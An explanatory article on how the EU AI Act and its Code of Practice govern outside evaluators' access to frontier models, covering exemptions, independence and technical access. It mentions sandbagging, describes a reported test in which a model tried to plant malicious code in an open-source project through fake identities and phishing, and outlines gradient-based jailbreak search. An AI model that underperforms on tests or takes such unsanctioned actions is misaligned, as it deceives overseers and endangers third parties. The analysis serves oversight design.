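# External evaluator access under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI

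## What do the EU rules require, and where do outside evaluators come in?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a recruitment tool or a chatbot. One chapter concerns the models underneath those products, and it requires the companies with the most capable models to test them for large-scale dangers. External evaluator access concerns whether people with no stake in the company can also test a model, at what point, and how much of it the company must open to them. Three sets of provisions address this access. Two are in a voluntary code of practice that most of the large Western developers have signed, and one is in the Act itself.

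### General-purpose models and systemic risk

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is the company that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market.

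Every provider has some duties, mostly paperwork. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires a provider to keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model openly, including its weights, are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

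Only that last category matters here. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. The European Commission's questions and answers describe it more simply as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, so the models in this category can change as the technology advances.

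The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter the category. Either technical tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The panel is a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps such as multiplications). The Commission may change this threshold as technology develops.

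Computation is a convenient measure because a company can add it up before testing the model. But it measures what went into a model, and two models trained with the same amount of computation may differ a good deal in what they can do. This is probably why exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption.

### The duty to evaluate

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four further duties. They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave or get past its safeguards. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

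The article does not specify who does the testing. The closest the Act comes is *Recital 114*, a numbered paragraph in its preamble. It states that providers should carry out the necessary evaluations, especially before a model first goes on the market, including running and "documenting adversarial testing of models, also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Recitals explain the purpose of the articles and guide their interpretation, but they create no duties of their own.

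On a plain reading, a company that tests only with its own staff satisfies this wording. One can argue that "as appropriate" implies outside testing for a really dangerous model, and industry and the supporters of outside testing later disputed this point. When the first draft of the code of practice proposed testing by outsiders, The Decoder observed in *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* that the Act itself did not yet provide for such audits. Any general duty to bring in outsiders before release therefore has to come from the code.

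### The Code of Practice

The Act lets providers rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard (a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request). According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the Code in a multi-stakeholder process, and it came out on 10 July 2025. It has three separately authored chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter deals with evaluating models for systemic risk, and it concerns only the few companies that make the most advanced models.

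Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups behind the safety chapter, with six vice-chairs. Their text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, has four appendices and ten commitments, each with more detailed measures. Most of what matters for outside evaluators is in one measure and one appendix.

Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider that signs can show that it complies with the Act by adhering to the Code, and the Commission promises it less administrative work and more legal certainty. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for showing compliance.

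However, a signatory could in principle follow the Code and still be found to have evaluated its model badly. The chapter's first stated objective includes the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Some commentary overstates the Code's legal effect. The law firm UGGC Avocats wrote in *AI Act* that adherence gives suppliers a presumption of compliance, but Article 55 attaches a presumption of conformity to harmonised standards, not to codes of practice.

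The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must prove compliance on transparency and copyright another way, but its commitments on outside evaluation are the same as OpenAI's. The safety chapter has no practical effect on a signatory until that company makes a model with systemic risk, so the list slightly overstates how many companies the chapter affects.

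Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code's publication, that it would not sign.

The duty to evaluate in Article 55 applies to Meta despite its refusal to sign the Code, provided it has a model with systemic risk on the EU market. But a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Act does not define what is adequate. Meta could propose purely internal testing and cite recital 114, and the Commission would have to decide whether that was enough. UGGC Avocats noted that the Commission had already announced stricter controls for companies that do not sign. Officials will probably compare any alternative with the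 Code, but no article obliges them to require the same outside tests.

### The risks that signatories must test for

A signatory carries out a full assessment before placing a model on the market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, using model evaluations as part of the analysis, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It then describes this process to the AI Office in a Model Report.

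Part of the identification is open-ended. The company looks for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and judges which of them are systemic for its model. Four risks, however, are on the list every time:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (CBRN): the model makes attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials easier or worse, for example by lowering the barrier for someone who wants to build one.
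- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

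These four risks shape the market for outside evaluators because the Code applies the duty to involve them to each systemic risk separately. A virologist who can tell whether a model's advice on a pathogen would really help an attacker is unlikely to be the right person to test whether the model conceals its abilities from its testers. The chapter lists matters such as privacy, discrimination and the concentration of power as examples for the open-ended search, so an outside evaluation of those depends on the company first concluding that the risk is systemic.

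### The timetable

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the provision on fines did not take effect with them (*Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). The chapter that gives the Commission power to run its own evaluations began to apply only on 2 August 2026. For a year, therefore, providers had binding duties but no regulator could penalise a breach. The Commission can now investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

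Under the transitional rules in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. This extension matters less over time because the leading developers replace their best models every few months.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to its preamble, late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The best-known change delays the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category of products for sensitive uses. Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) that these rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for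 systems that are part of a regulated product. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images.

The delay does not apply to the chapter on general-purpose models, which still has a start date of 2 August 2025. The articles on systemic-risk classification and on the Commission's evaluations are unchanged in the Commission's edition of the Act, consolidated to 27 July 2026.

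The AI Office has begun enforcement with written requests for information. On 24 August 2026, it formally asked leading AI companies for details of their security practices, according to Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. The 60-member scientific panel had held its first meeting by the end of July, The Brussels Times reported in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

### Why a provider's own tests may not be enough

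If no outside evaluator takes part, a signatory to the Code writes the criteria for acceptable risk, runs and scores the tests, and decides whether the model has passed. It also earns money if the model passes. The AI Office sees the result in the company's own report.

A company's own evaluation can understate a model's capabilities even if no one cheats. The result depends heavily on elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do with better prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training. A team that stops early gets a lower score, which suits a company that wants to release the model. A model may also underperform on purpose when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code obliges evaluators to minimise both problems, but whether they have tried hard enough is a matter of judgement, so a second team with other methods and no launch date to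 meet is a sensible check. The first draft of the Code gave two reasons for outside testing: a more accurate assessment of risks and safeguards, and assurance for people outside the company.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported on 4 August 2026 on cyber evaluations it had run the week before. According to Wright's summary, there were 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the most serious, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, using fake identities and phishing emails to win over a developer. This is decent evidence that outside tests produce useful findings, though it does not establish that Anthropic's own testers had missed the tendency. The case is also a warning, because the test itself put a real project at risk.

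Outside evaluation also calls for caution because internal teams usually know the model better, and each additional person with deep access increases the risk of a leak. The Code directs companies to weigh that risk when they grant such access. It therefore uses outside evaluation to supplement internal evaluation, not replace it.

The AI Office currently has too few staff to test every model itself. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 EU budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that had urged the Commission to use its new powers early, argued that with so few people the Office should concentrate on the handful of companies with the most capable models. Even then, the Office will mostly be reading what those companies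 send, and it will need some reason to believe that information.

### The three routes

Before release, signatories must have independent external evaluators test the model under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, unless an exemption applies. An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or in its management, and reaches its conclusions without the company's control. After release, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of such evaluators free access for research, again with an exemption for models that count as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model.

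The remaining route does not depend on the Code. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do it on its behalf. A separate Commission regulation of July 2026 sets out the procedure.

In practice, the most important difference is who chooses the evaluator. Under both Code routes, the company chooses, and only companies that signed the Code have made this commitment. Article 92 applies to every provider, including non-signatories such as Meta, and lets the Commission choose the evaluator, but the Commission may also decide not to act.

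| | Evaluators engaged before release | Researchers given access after release | Experts appointed by the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the rule | Appendix 3.5 of the Code | Measure 3.5 of the Code | Article 92 of the AI Act |
| Companies covered | Signatories with a systemic-risk model | Signatories with a systemic-risk model | All providers of general-purpose models, signatories or not |
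| Who picks the evaluator | The company | The company, from applicants, using criteria it publishes | The Commission |
| When it happens | During the full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and in later full reassessments | While the model is on the market | When the AI Office finds its information on compliance insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
| Purpose | To test the company's view of each systemic risk before release | To find risks that show up after release | To check compliance or investigate systemic risks at EU level |
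| Main way out for the company | The model is similarly safe or safer, or an early search finds no qualified evaluator | The model is similarly safe or safer | None once the Commission requests access; refusal can bring a fine |

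## When must a provider use an outside evaluator, and who qualifies?

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires providers to bring in outside evaluators before release, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" or the provider has looked for an evaluator and failed to find one. How often outsiders test models depends largely on how the terms in this rule are defined.

### The duty comes with the full assessment

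Under Measure 1.2, a signatory runs lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points it sets itself, such as a certain amount of training computation or a stage of development. These tests can be fully automated. They need not meet the standards of Appendix 3, so the signatory can run them without an outside evaluator. But the model evaluations in the full risk assessment must follow Appendix 3, including the part on outside evaluators.

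A signatory must carry out a full assessment before release, and another if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for release no longer holds. This could happen because further training or new tools have materially changed what the model can do, or because a serious incident has occurred. If the signatory changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. It must also update the Model Report for its most capable models every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is less than a month from release, or the model is similarly safe or safer for every risk.

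Each update is based on a full assessment, but the company need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. It can therefore argue that an earlier outside evaluation still holds. This is reasonable if the model has barely changed, but less reasonable if someone has since found a much better way to draw out its abilities.

The deadline is tied to placing a model on the market, so it doesn't apply to a company that uses a powerful model only in-house, for instance to write its own code. Such a company must use outside evaluators only if its lighter tests lead it to start a full assessment.

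### Each risk needs its own evaluation

A signatory with a new flagship model must decide separately for each systemic risk whether it needs an outside evaluator. This covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and any other risk the signatory has found to be systemic. An outside cyber test, for example, does not count towards the biological risk. One organisation may evaluate several risks if it has the expertise for each.

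External evaluators' tests must also meet the same standards as the provider's own. They must be scientifically rigorous, use state-of-the-art elicitation, and assess whether the safeguards hold up under attack. A few days of informal prompting by an outside academic would not satisfy the appendix.

An evaluator under Appendix 3.5 tests the model, whereas a compliance auditor checks whether the developer followed the law. For example, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to retain a third party every year to audit their compliance with that law.

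### The exemption for similarly safe or safer models

The reasoning for this exemption is sensible enough. If a company has assessed a large model and then releases a smaller, weaker version, a second round of outside tests would probably add little.

The comparison begins with a safe reference model. To serve as one for a given risk, a model must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have gone through a full assessment, with its risks found acceptable and its Model Report received by the AI Office. The company must also have enough insight into how the reference model works. Samwald and colleagues let the company assume this for its own models, but for anyone else's model only if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. Most companies will therefore use their own models as references. Lastly, there must be no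 other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then pass three tests against the reference model:

- Scenarios: the company does not reasonably foresee a materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- Scores: on relevant, state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
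- Characteristics: the company knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk has grown.

For the scores and the characteristics, the provider must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

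According to the Code's glossary, "model" means a single version in these comparisons, although in most of the chapter it covers all the versions that together create the risk. A variant with weaker safeguards therefore does not inherit the main version's exemption.

#### A worked example

Suppose a company released Model A in January after a full assessment and plans to release Model B in June. The benchmarks and scores here are invented, and the scores have a margin of error of two percentage points.

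| Risk | Benchmark | Model A (reference) | Model B (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 54% | 53% |
| CBRN | Planning a chemical synthesis | 47% | 47% |
| Cyber offence | Finding known software flaws | 68% | 69% |
| Cyber offence | Building working exploits | 31% | 52% |

Model B does no better than Model A on CBRN. If the company also foresees no new scenario and knows of no relevant difference between the models, it does not need an outside evaluator to test Model B for that risk.

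On cyber offence, the change in the score for finding flaws is within the margin of error, but the score for building exploits has risen by 21 points. All the scores have to be level or lower, and this gain is clearly not minor, so the company must look for an outside cyber evaluator. It must also make separate comparisons for loss of control and harmful manipulation. It may struggle to show that the risk of losing control of the model is unchanged, because the model is now much better at hacking.

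Equal benchmark scores are not enough for the exemption on CBRN either. Suppose Model B has the same scores as Model A but, unlike Model A, can operate automated laboratory equipment. An attacker could then use Model B to carry out experiments as well as plan them. That is a materially different scenario, so the exemption no longer applies.

#### Where the exemption could leak

The company picks the benchmarks. If both models score 97% on an old biology test, the scores mean very little because the test is too easy to separate them. The requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should rule out such a test, but the company first judges what is state of the art.

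Small gains can also add up. Suppose each new model scores two points higher on virology than the last, and the company treats every gain as negligible. After five releases the score has risen ten points, and no outsider has tested the models for CBRN risks. Appendix 2, as written, allows this, because each exempt model can become the next reference model once the company has completed its assessment and filed its report. A careful company would also compare each model with the oldest one in the chain. If the AI Office noticed the ten-point rise, it could argue that the rise gives reasonable grounds to doubt the exemption.

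The appendix also doesn't require that an outsider ever tested the reference model. A model from before July 2025 can serve as the reference without any assessment under the Code. This concession matters less as those models age, because by late 2026 a company's best new model will seldom score as low as they do. They will mostly help small or cheap models qualify for the exemption. The exemption should be rare for flagship models in general, since companies usually release them because they score higher than earlier ones.

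If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference model or do all the work it skipped, including the outside evaluation. The exempt model can apparently stay on the market in the meantime, unless the company concludes that the model's risks are no longer acceptable.

### The exemption after a failed search

A signatory may also go ahead without an outside evaluator if it tried and failed to appoint a qualified one. It must have searched early and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The Code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days.

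Timing will probably decide many of these cases. Under the Code, at least another 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so the call and the tests together take at least eight weeks, plus time to negotiate a contract. A company that starts its search a month before launch has probably left too little time, and could hardly describe that search as early.

A company that relies on the exemption must take into account the extra uncertainty from having no outside evaluation when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code already requires a safety margin in that decision, to allow for problems such as tests that fail to draw out everything the model can do. Widening that margin is the natural way to account for the extra uncertainty.

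In another invented case, a company treats a score of 60% on its exploit benchmark as the point where a model needs much stronger safeguards. Its own team measures 52%. With the usual margin of five points, the model counts as 57% and the company can release it. If the company doubles the margin to ten points because it had no outside check, the model counts as 62% and the company must put the stronger safeguards in place before release. But the Code does not specify how much wider the margin has to be. Another company with the same score could widen its margin by one point, release the model and claim to have taken the uncertainty into account.

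Another weakness is that Appendix 3.5 sets no minimum fee for the work. A company could offer a low fee and awkward contract terms, then truthfully report that no qualified evaluator had accepted. The Code's preamble requires signatories to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. A sham search would therefore not comply, but the AI Office would still have to ask what the company had offered.

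Even so, the Code is stricter than what some companies had promised voluntarily. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one provider's promise to have outsiders stress-test its safeguards if the company decides a release warrants it and "if high quality third-party testing is available". The framework scored 25% in that assessment for having third parties replicate its evaluations. Under Appendix 3.5, the company no longer decides whether a release warrants outside testing, and it must search for outside testing before claiming that none was available.

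Small and medium-sized companies have the same duty. They may contact the AI Office, which may provide support or resources.

### What makes an evaluator qualified

An evaluator must have significant expertise in the particular risk and be skilled and experienced in testing models. A virologist who has never evaluated a model and a machine-learning engineer who knows no virology could meet this requirement together, as members of one organisation, but neither could meet it alone.

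As a rough guide to the level required, Appendix 3.4 lists indications of competence for evaluation teams in general: a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published and recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. In a field as young as loss of control, equivalent experience from study or a neighbouring field is enough.

The evaluator also needs appropriate information security, both internally and in its dealings with others. The Code does not name a certificate or standard. The requirement is reasonable, since the evaluator may handle a model that will give instructions for culturing a pathogen. But it favours larger organisations, because a university group with excellent biologists may well have poor laptop security.

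Finally, an evaluator must have agreed to protect commercially confidential information, but only if it needs that information.

No public body accredits evaluators under the Code. The company applies these tests itself and explains the result to the AI Office afterwards. The AI Office evidently thought this too loose. On 12 June 2026, eleven months after the Code came out, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications required of outside evaluators hired by companies. The workshop was tentatively due on 15 July and was meant to inform the development of "robust requirements". It did not cover the experts whom the Commission itself may appoint, for whom the Act has separate rules. Signatories can also raise such questions in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs and that the European Commission describes as a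 way to apply the Code coherently. The companies that hire evaluators can therefore influence how officials interpret the rules on hiring them.

### What makes an evaluator independent

Under the glossary's definition, an independent evaluator must not depend on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates for finances, operations or management. The definition also calls for contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies to keep the signatory from controlling the evaluator's conclusions. It gives no figures or examples, so it helps to test it against the kinds of evaluator that companies use or might use.

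A contractor whom the company pays to run the tests can still qualify, because the definition bars financial dependence and a fee alone does not create it. A contractor that has twenty clients and could easily absorb the loss of this one probably qualifies, while one that gets 80% of its income from the company surely does not. The Code does not set a threshold between these cases. A contract clause that lets the company edit the conclusions would disqualify even a financially independent contractor, but a clause that only protects trade secrets should not.

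A non-profit that receives free credits to use the model is a harder case. Appendix 3.5 requires the company to give evaluators adequate resources, including computing budgets, so credits for the evaluation itself cannot count against independence, or a company would make its evaluators ineligible by complying. But if the non-profit also relies on free credits for the rest of its research, and the company can withdraw them at will, it could lose a year's work over a critical report, which looks a lot like operational dependence.

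*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) takes this concern further, arguing that independence depends on the arrangements under which an evaluator works as well as on the evaluator. Its diagnostic questions include who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access, on what terms and for how long, and whether the evaluator can publish, replicate and continue the work. The paper applied these questions to Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents. Kenya had access through the exercise itself, and the public record did not give the duration of that access or the terms for renewing it. By this standard, hardly anyone who tests an unreleased model is fully independent, because the company can always decline to invite them next time. The Code cannot sensibly require that much independence, or almost nobody would qualify. The AI Office can still use the questions to identify arrangements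 that a check of ownership and income would miss.

A government safety institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, qualifies most easily. Taxpayers fund it, and no AI company manages it. However, it relies on companies for early access because it has no regulation to enforce, as the chairs of the Code's safety chapter pointed out in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The definition also considers only dependence on the company, so an institute would not be disqualified by its government's own interests. For example, the government may want its national champion to succeed or may prefer to keep a discovered cyber capability to itself.

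Conflicts of interest can also arise when an evaluator hires people from the laboratory whose models it tests. These people are often the best qualified because they have built similar tests at the laboratory. A researcher on loan who still draws a salary from the company should not judge its model, and a former employee with a large shareholding has a clear financial interest in a successful launch. Someone who left years ago and sold their shares is much less of a concern. The definition leaves these matters to the evaluator's conflict-of-interest policy and does not set a waiting period or prohibit shareholdings.

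The same difficulty can arise when an evaluator relies on donations from someone who owns a large stake in the company. Whether the evaluator qualifies may then depend on whether the donor is an "associate", which the glossary does not define.

### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have drawn up a voluntary standard called AEF-1. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) described it as a set of "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the specific characteristics under test. AEF-1 is probably the standard that Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* page advertised for the launch of a network of independent evaluation organisations. The initials match, and Charnock and colleagues credit AEF-1 to Conrad Stosz and others. Stosz, a former acting director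 of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was one of the speakers for the launch.

A signatory to the Code commits to finding an evaluator and giving it adequate access. AEF-1 sets conditions for the evaluation, which an evaluator can insist on before it accepts the work. Charnock and colleagues expected emerging standards to save both parties time in negotiation. They also observed that neither document describes concretely when each kind of access is necessary, so what counts as adequate access remains open to dispute.

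Meeting AEF-1 does not prove that an evaluator is qualified under the Code, which predates it. AEF-1 might be more useful for judging why a company failed to find an evaluator. If every qualified evaluator turned the company down because its offer fell short of AEF-1, the company would find it hard to blame a shortage of evaluators.

### The provider chooses and then explains

Under Appendix 3.5, the company selects the evaluator, agrees the terms and can choose somebody else for the next model. The AI Office has no vote. It has to rely on what the company must disclose in the Model Report:

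- how the company decided to proceed, and whether and how the outside evaluators' input informed the decision (Measure 7.2)
- if it used an outside evaluator, why it chose that one, judged by the qualification criteria (Measure 7.4)
- if it used none, how it met the conditions for an exemption (Measure 7.4)
- if it relied on a similarly safe or safer model, how both that model and the reference model meet the tests in Appendix 2 (Measure 7.3).

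The report must also include any available reports from the evaluators themselves, within the limits of confidentiality.

This list has a small gap. The duty to engage evaluators applies to each risk, but Measure 7.4 requires a justification if "no independent external evaluator was involved". A company that engaged an evaluator for cyber risk but couldn't find one for manipulation could claim that it doesn't have to provide a justification. Reading the measure in line with its purpose would defeat that claim, and it would help if the AI Office said so explicitly.

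The explanation may also arrive late. The company normally gives the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days after that date, provided it sends an interim report first. The interim report must describe how the company decided to proceed, including any input from outsiders, but it need not explain the choice of evaluator. The AI Office may therefore not receive that explanation until three weeks after the public has started using the model.

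Letting the company choose is practical because it knows the model and can arrange a test quickly, and the AI Office hardly has the staff to make every appointment. But it also gives evaluators a reason to go easy on the company, since they know that nothing in the appendix stops it from dropping an evaluator that was too thorough. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) considers placing a fund between the party that pays and the party that evaluates. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association. Pooling would make an evaluator's income less dependent on any one company. It would do less to reduce dependence on the industry as a whole, and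 it would not help at all if each company still picked its own evaluator.

### How many qualified evaluators are there?

Nobody seems to have counted the evaluators who qualify, but demand is easier to estimate. The chairs of the safety chapter assumed when drafting it that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute page. If each has one non-exempt model, the four compulsory risks alone would require 20 to 60 outside evaluations per round of releases, and the leading companies release new models several times a year. The chairs also warned that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years. If the Commission treated all of those as systemic-risk models, demand would be many times higher.

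The highest figure for the supply of evaluators is over 70 organisations, the European Commission's count of those at the AI Office's workshop for evaluators in December 2024, including research institutions, businesses and public bodies. The workshop fed into the AI Office's Network of Evaluators, but membership is not a qualification. People and organisations belong to the network if they took part in that workshop or another in April 2025 and agreed to be included. Some members may be excellent evaluators, but the attendance figure mainly shows how many organisations were interested.

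The list of speakers at the launch of the AI Evaluator Forum, however, suggests that there are few established independent groups and that not all of them cover every risk. Apart from university researchers and Stosz, the speakers came from five organisations: Transluce, a non-profit research lab; METR, which tests what models can do autonomously; the biosecurity group SecureBio; the research institute RAND; and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. The list is not exhaustive, and it leaves out the government institutes and commercial testing firms.

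Limited funding may be one reason there are so few. Tech Policy Press described philanthropic funding as unpredictable and insufficient, and the obvious alternative source is the companies being evaluated.

When few qualified evaluators are available, a provider's claim that it searched and found none is more believable, above all for harmful manipulation, where it is less obvious who the established testers are. The shortage also makes it harder for evaluators to stay independent. If only three groups can test for a given risk and five companies need them in the same month, the evaluators will either turn some companies away or grow quickly on the companies' fees.

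## What access must evaluators get before a model is released?

A signatory that engages an outside evaluator under Appendix 3.5 must provide "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". Appendix 3.4 gives the details, and the same list applies to every team that evaluates a model for the full risk assessment, including the signatory's own staff. Outside evaluators still have no right to the same access as staff, because each item depends on what is "adequate" or "appropriate", and the signatory makes that judgement first.

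### Access to the model

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It passes them through many layers of calculation and produces a score for every token that could come next. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An ordinary user sees only the chosen tokens. Appendix 3.4 lists several other things that an evaluator may need:

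- Logits: the raw scores for the next token. A standard formula turns them into probabilities: raise the number e to the power of each score, then divide by the total for all tokens. If only three tokens were possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. A tester can see how close the model came to an answer it did not give.
- Activations: the intermediate numbers inside the layers. A tester can train a simple detector on them, which researchers call a probe, to look for signs that the model is holding back.
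- Gradients: measurements of how a small change to the input or to the model's internal numbers would make a given output more or less likely. A tester can use them to search systematically for a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that defeats the safeguards.
- Chains of thought: the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. It can help a tester tell ignorance from refusal, although it may not reflect everything that led to the answer.
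- The version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version if the company has one. It lets a tester measure what the model can do separately from what it refuses to do.

Logits are most useful for rare behaviour. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving one particular harmful answer to a question. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, but if a million users asked the same question, about 100 would get it. With logits, the tester can calculate the answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This covers only one wording of the answer, so it doesn't replace ordinary testing.

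The list in Appendix 3.4 doesn't include fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples) or access to the model's weights (the internal numbers that training sets). But Appendix 3.2 names fine-tuning as a way to draw out a model's abilities, and Appendix 3.3 names fine-tuning attacks as a way to test safeguards. Outside evaluations have to meet both appendices, so an evaluator has a good argument for fine-tuning access.

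Appendix 3.2 requires testers to at least match the people who could realistically misuse the model. This is a minimum, so a company can't cite it to limit testers to that level of access. A company might also argue that nobody can fine-tune a model available only through a chat window, but that doesn't hold if the company publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service, or if someone steals the weights.

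### Information, time and resources

An evaluator must also receive information about the model, as appropriate for the risk and the test method. The appendix lists model specifications (including the system prompt, which contains instructions given to the model before a conversation), relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results. From the system prompt, an evaluator might learn that a model declines a question it could answer because it was instructed to. From the training data, an evaluator might find that the model has already seen the test questions, which would make its score meaningless.

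Evaluators must have enough time to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example, though Charnock and colleagues sometimes describe it as a requirement. The wording allows a shorter period when, for instance, the evaluator is re-running an existing test. A company would struggle to justify offering only five days for a new test of a serious risk.

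Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, build special tools or repeat failed tests, so they tend to find only the obvious weaknesses. A longer evaluation may delay the release, and the model may change substantially between testing and release. The company could address these changes by planning a short retest of the final version.

Finally, evaluators need enough staff, engineering support, and computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs. The company may rely on an outside evaluator's assurance about staffing. Engineering support matters because bugs can badly distort a result. If a model can solve 60 of 100 tasks and the testing software crashes on a third of those 60, the model may appear to solve only 40. The appendix mentions fixing bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

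### What counts as adequate or appropriate?

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" but not "adequate". "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice is what providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate risk. The state of the art goes beyond best practice and is the forefront of research, governance and technology.

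Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation in every evaluation it covers, so a company can't defend limited access just by pointing to its competitors if that access prevents such elicitation. The preamble drafted by Samwald and colleagues is less strict, with signatories recognising that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. These provisions limit companies' ability to set their own standard. If best practice were always enough, they could all refuse to give outsiders gradients, and refusing would be the accepted practice. The European Commission also describes the whole chapter as outlining "concrete state-of-the-art practices", which suggests that officials expect more than the industry norm.

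The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum set. Appendix 3.4 requires adequate access "including, as appropriate," access to activations, gradients, logits and other listed items. An evaluator can argue that the company must provide all of these by default and justify withholding any, but the company can argue that "as appropriate" applies to each item, so the evaluator must first show a need for it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) presents the items as examples of adequate access, which is a looser reading than the glossary supports.

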